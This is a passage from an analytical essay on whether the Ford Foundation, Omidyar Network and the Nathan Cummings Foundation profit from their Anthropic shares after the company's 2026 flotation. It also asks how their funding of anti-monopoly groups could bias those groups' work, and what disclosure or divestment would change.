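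Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, according to *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The company then sold shares to the public at $83, and trading began on 19 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced. The table multiplies the number of shares each foundation could have bought at $30 by the $83 offering price and by the price on the morning of 4 December.

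| Buyer | Paid in 2024 | Shares after the split | Value at $83 | Value at $114.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $5 million | 1.67 million | $138 million | $191 million |
| Omidyar Network | $1.5 million | 500,000 | $41.5 million | $57 million |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | $1 million | 333,000 | $28 million | $38 million |
| Total | $7.5 million | 2.5 million | $207.5 million | $286 million |

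These values assume that nobody has sold. Ford apparently hadn't by mid-November, because *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) listed it among the buyers about to gain from the flotation. It is less clear whether the other two have sold.

The price also moves a lot. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that it closed at just over $97 on the first day. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reports in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) that it reached a record $124.17 on 4 December before dropping to $114.44, 5.45% below the previous close. That fall took about $16.5 million off the three holdings in a morning, more than twice what the foundations had paid for them.

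### Whether the donors profit from the advocacy

These foundations took up the anti-monopoly cause before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so their shares in the company can't explain that choice. The shares could still affect what the foundations do now, and the incentive has become much stronger. In 2024 Omidyar Network's foundation gave $800,000 to three of the main groups critical of corporate power. It had just bought its Anthropic shares for $1.5 million, so the groups' advocacy would have had to raise the share price by more than half to cover the grants. At the flotation price, a 2% rise would be enough.

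Some of the buyers hold far more Anthropic stock relative to their assets than others do. At $83 a share, Ford's holding is worth less than 1% of the $16 billion it had in 2024. Omidyar Network's is worth a tenth of the assets it reported for the end of 2025, though that total may already include the shares at an earlier value.

However, a donor would profit only if the advocacy helped Anthropic, and much of it wouldn't. An investor trying to raise Anthropic's share price would have chosen different grantees. Some proposals would help the company, such as making Google open Android phones to rival assistants. But a public option would give it a new competitor, and stronger liability would raise its costs. Separating cloud companies from model developers would probably force Amazon and Google to sell their Anthropic shares, which could lower the price for a while, even if it later left Anthropic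 with suppliers that no longer competed with it. The Open Markets Institute, which both Ford and Omidyar Network have funded, also opposed the antitrust exemption that Anthropic wanted.

A subtler worry is that a donor might be happy for its grantees to attack Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. That preference would show up in what the groups publish.

### eBay and Amazon

An older accusation concerns Pierre Omidyar's fortune. The conservative Washington Examiner's *This billionaire could gain from the ‘anti-monopoly’ summit he’s sponsoring* points out that Omidyar made his money by founding eBay, which competes with Amazon, and that Omidyar Network helped pay for a conference full of Amazon's critics. Lina Khan, who sued Amazon when she chaired the FTC, was due to give the main speech. Omidyar Network had also funded two of the conference's other sponsors, the American Economic Liberties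 Project and the campaign group Demand Progress.

Omidyar had a substantial financial interest in eBay. He held 23 million shares in 2020, and Democracy Fund, another of his philanthropic organisations, had eBay stock in its endowment. The remedies could well favour eBay. A rule against marketplaces promoting their own products would burden Amazon much more, because eBay mostly hosts other people's sales.

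But although the Examiner has evidence of an interest, it has none that the interest guided the grants. Omidyar Network's most detailed antitrust work was on Google's advertising business, where eBay had much less to gain. The Ford and Hewlett foundations backed the same movement, and their fortunes came from cars and electronics, not eBay. Omidyar Network told the Examiner that it had long supported strong antitrust enforcement to "spur American innovation" and was proud to sponsor the event. The statement as printed doesn't mention eBay.

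An antitrust judgment that badly hurt Amazon might raise the value of Omidyar's eBay shares but lower the value of Omidyar Network's Anthropic shares, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and suppliers.

### Whether the donors steer the findings

Barry Lynn believes that New America fired him for criticising Google, one of its donors. His dismissal is one of the anti-monopoly movement's founding stories, so the movement can hardly reject the worry that donors' interests compromise the work they fund. If Google's money could influence a think tank in this way, the Ford Foundation's could too.

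Omidyar Network and AI Now both say that funders don't control what grantees publish. Such terms help because a grantee can point to them if a donor complains, but they can't stop a grantee from guessing what a donor would like to read. A more useful test is whether groups have criticised Anthropic while they needed money from its shareholders.

AI Now's *Artificial Power* is the best test. When it came out in June 2025, AI Now had probably received, or was due to receive, a grant that Omidyar Network's foundation had approved but not yet paid at the end of 2024. AI Now also had good reason to want another grant from Ford, because its previous one had run out in March. The report nevertheless treated Anthropic's early opposition to California's safety bill as evidence of bad faith, and complained about the company's role in writing government testing standards. Ford partly owned Anthropic,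 but still gave AI Now a new grant five months after the report came out.

Open Markets' paper of October 2026, which called the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", is a weaker test, though it looks like a better one. Ford's last documented grant to the institute was for use until September 2026, and Omidyar Network's last documented payments date from 2024, so Open Markets may have had no money from either when the paper appeared. Still, a group whose grant has just ended has at least as much reason to please the donor as a group whose grant has two years left. A new Ford grant to Open Markets would be good evidence that Ford tolerates such criticism, but the lack of one would mean little, because foundations drop grantees for many ordinary reasons.

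Zephyr Teachout's attack on the exemption shouldn't count. The Examiner lists her as a speaker at the conference Omidyar Network sponsored, but that is very different from depending on a donor for a salary.

Neither usable test can detect a report that a group decided not to write, since outsiders can't see that decision. But the tests do rule out a general understanding that Anthropic was off limits.

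Donors can influence findings much more easily by choosing researchers who already agree with them. Omidyar Network picks its own grantees, and the European fellowship on AI and market power started from the premise that a few companies are dominant. An economist who thought AI markets were competitive would have had little chance of getting funding from either. Donors who choose this way don't need to censor anything, and their grantees can truthfully say that no donor changed their work.

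Because donors chose which groups to fund, the groups' agreement is less impressive, but that doesn't make any particular claim false. Nvidia's share of the accelerator market doesn't depend on who paid for the report that cites it. Claims that depend on judgement, such as AI Now's view that AI consistently fails ordinary people, warrant more caution, because a differently chosen set of researchers might well have reached another conclusion.

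Disclosure could help, but the usual list of donors would show only that Ford supports a think tank, not that Ford owns part of the company the think tank is writing about. Journalism raises a similar question, and ImpactAlpha handled it well in its article on the share purchase, disclosing that Omidyar Network and Ford had sponsored its projects and that Ford was an investor in ImpactAlpha.

### Private wealth and public policy

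Some critics would object even if the donors had no shares and never spoke to their grantees. One is the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates liberal philanthropy. In *Omidyar's Political Machine*, it counts $1.2 billion in payments by Omidyar's grantmaking groups between 2004 and 2020, most of it to organisations it considers left-wing. It accuses him of disguising political support as charity and of using a fortune made under capitalism to corrupt that system.

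Much of this criticism is an objection to Omidyar's politics. Conservative donors paid for the legal movement that the anti-monopoly movement copied. Anyone who objects to rich people financing campaigns over the meaning of the Sherman Act has to object to the funding of both movements.

Some scholars of philanthropy raise concerns about large donors that apply whatever cause they fund. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that a large foundation is a form of power that neither voters nor customers can hold to account. The public also helps fund such foundations through tax relief. If a donor's deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a $1 million gift costs the donor $650,000 and the Treasury $350,000, though the donor alone decides where the money goes. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even a beneficial gift can damage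 equality between citizens if it lets the giver settle questions in which everyone should have a say.

Reich would keep foundations, because he thinks they can justify themselves by paying for long-term experiments that companies and governments won't try, as long as the public then decides what to adopt. Paying a university centre to design a public option for AI meets that condition quite well, and better than funding a campaign to pass a particular bill. Omidyar Network can fund such campaigns through its limited liability company, whose gifts to lobbying groups earn no charitable deduction. Using the company weakens the complaint about tax relief but strengthens the one about accountability, because the company doesn't have to publish its grants.

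The usual reply is that the AI industry spends far more. Documented grants to the main groups and fellows have come to about $2 million a year since 2023, while Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, about 65 times as much. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the lobbying total includes clients outside the AI industry and the grants total leaves out whatever Omidyar Network's company gave. Research money is harder to compare, because no published total covers what AI companies give to universities and think tanks. For example, Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation together gave New America more than $21 million between 1999 and 2017, while documented grants to all of these critics since 2023 total $6.4 million.

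The reply is right about the balance of money, but it doesn't answer Reich, because a debate between Google's shareholders and Pierre Omidyar is still a debate between rich people. The figures do show that removing only the foundations would leave the companies with even less opposition.

Far more private money may soon enter the debate, and most of it will come from AI. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the flotation price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). By contrast, Omidyar Network has committed less than $2 billion in grants and investments since 2004. Nonprofits hope that Anthropic's founders and staff will give to causes such as global health and animal welfare, and nothing suggests that the founders plan to spend the money on competition policy. But a thousandth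 of their pledge would be $112 million, more than 17 times the documented grants to the industry's critics, so people who worry about Omidyar's influence on AI policy have much more reason to worry about the influence of Anthropic's founders.

### What disclosure and divestment would change

Omidyar Network could say how many Anthropic shares it still owns and whether its charitable foundation or its company holds them, and it could publish the company's grants. Ford and Nathan Cummings could give the same details about their shares. Grantees could add a sentence about these holdings to anything they publish on Anthropic. Readers would then know how large the donors' financial interest is and could decide how much to discount the work, though they still wouldn't know whether that interest had changed anyone's mind.

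Selling the shares would go further, because a donor that owns no part of Anthropic can't gain from a rise in its price. The three foundations told ImpactAlpha they were prepared to sell if the company failed to live up to its stated values. They would give up very little formal power by selling. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion and $83 a share, their 2.5 million shares would be 0.014% of the roughly 18 billion in total. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now choose a majority of the board. Kubzansky had said in 2024 that the investors were "under no illusions" about their influence. Some supporters were more hopeful. *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, an opinion article in ImpactAlpha,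 accepted that the purchase brought no specific voting rights but said the foundations might still "punch above their weight" by advising the company.

A sale would also turn the paper gain into cash, and the foundations would presumably spend some of it on grants. Gains from Anthropic's success would then fund Anthropic's critics. That would be odd, but it would not be a conflict of interest. Similarly, if Omidyar sold all his eBay shares, he would have nothing to gain from a case against Amazon, but he would still be a billionaire and still hold views about antitrust.

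Neither step would address how donors choose their grantees. To do that, a foundation would have to fund some people likely to disagree with it, for instance by paying an economist who doubts the concentration argument to check a grantee's figures before publication.
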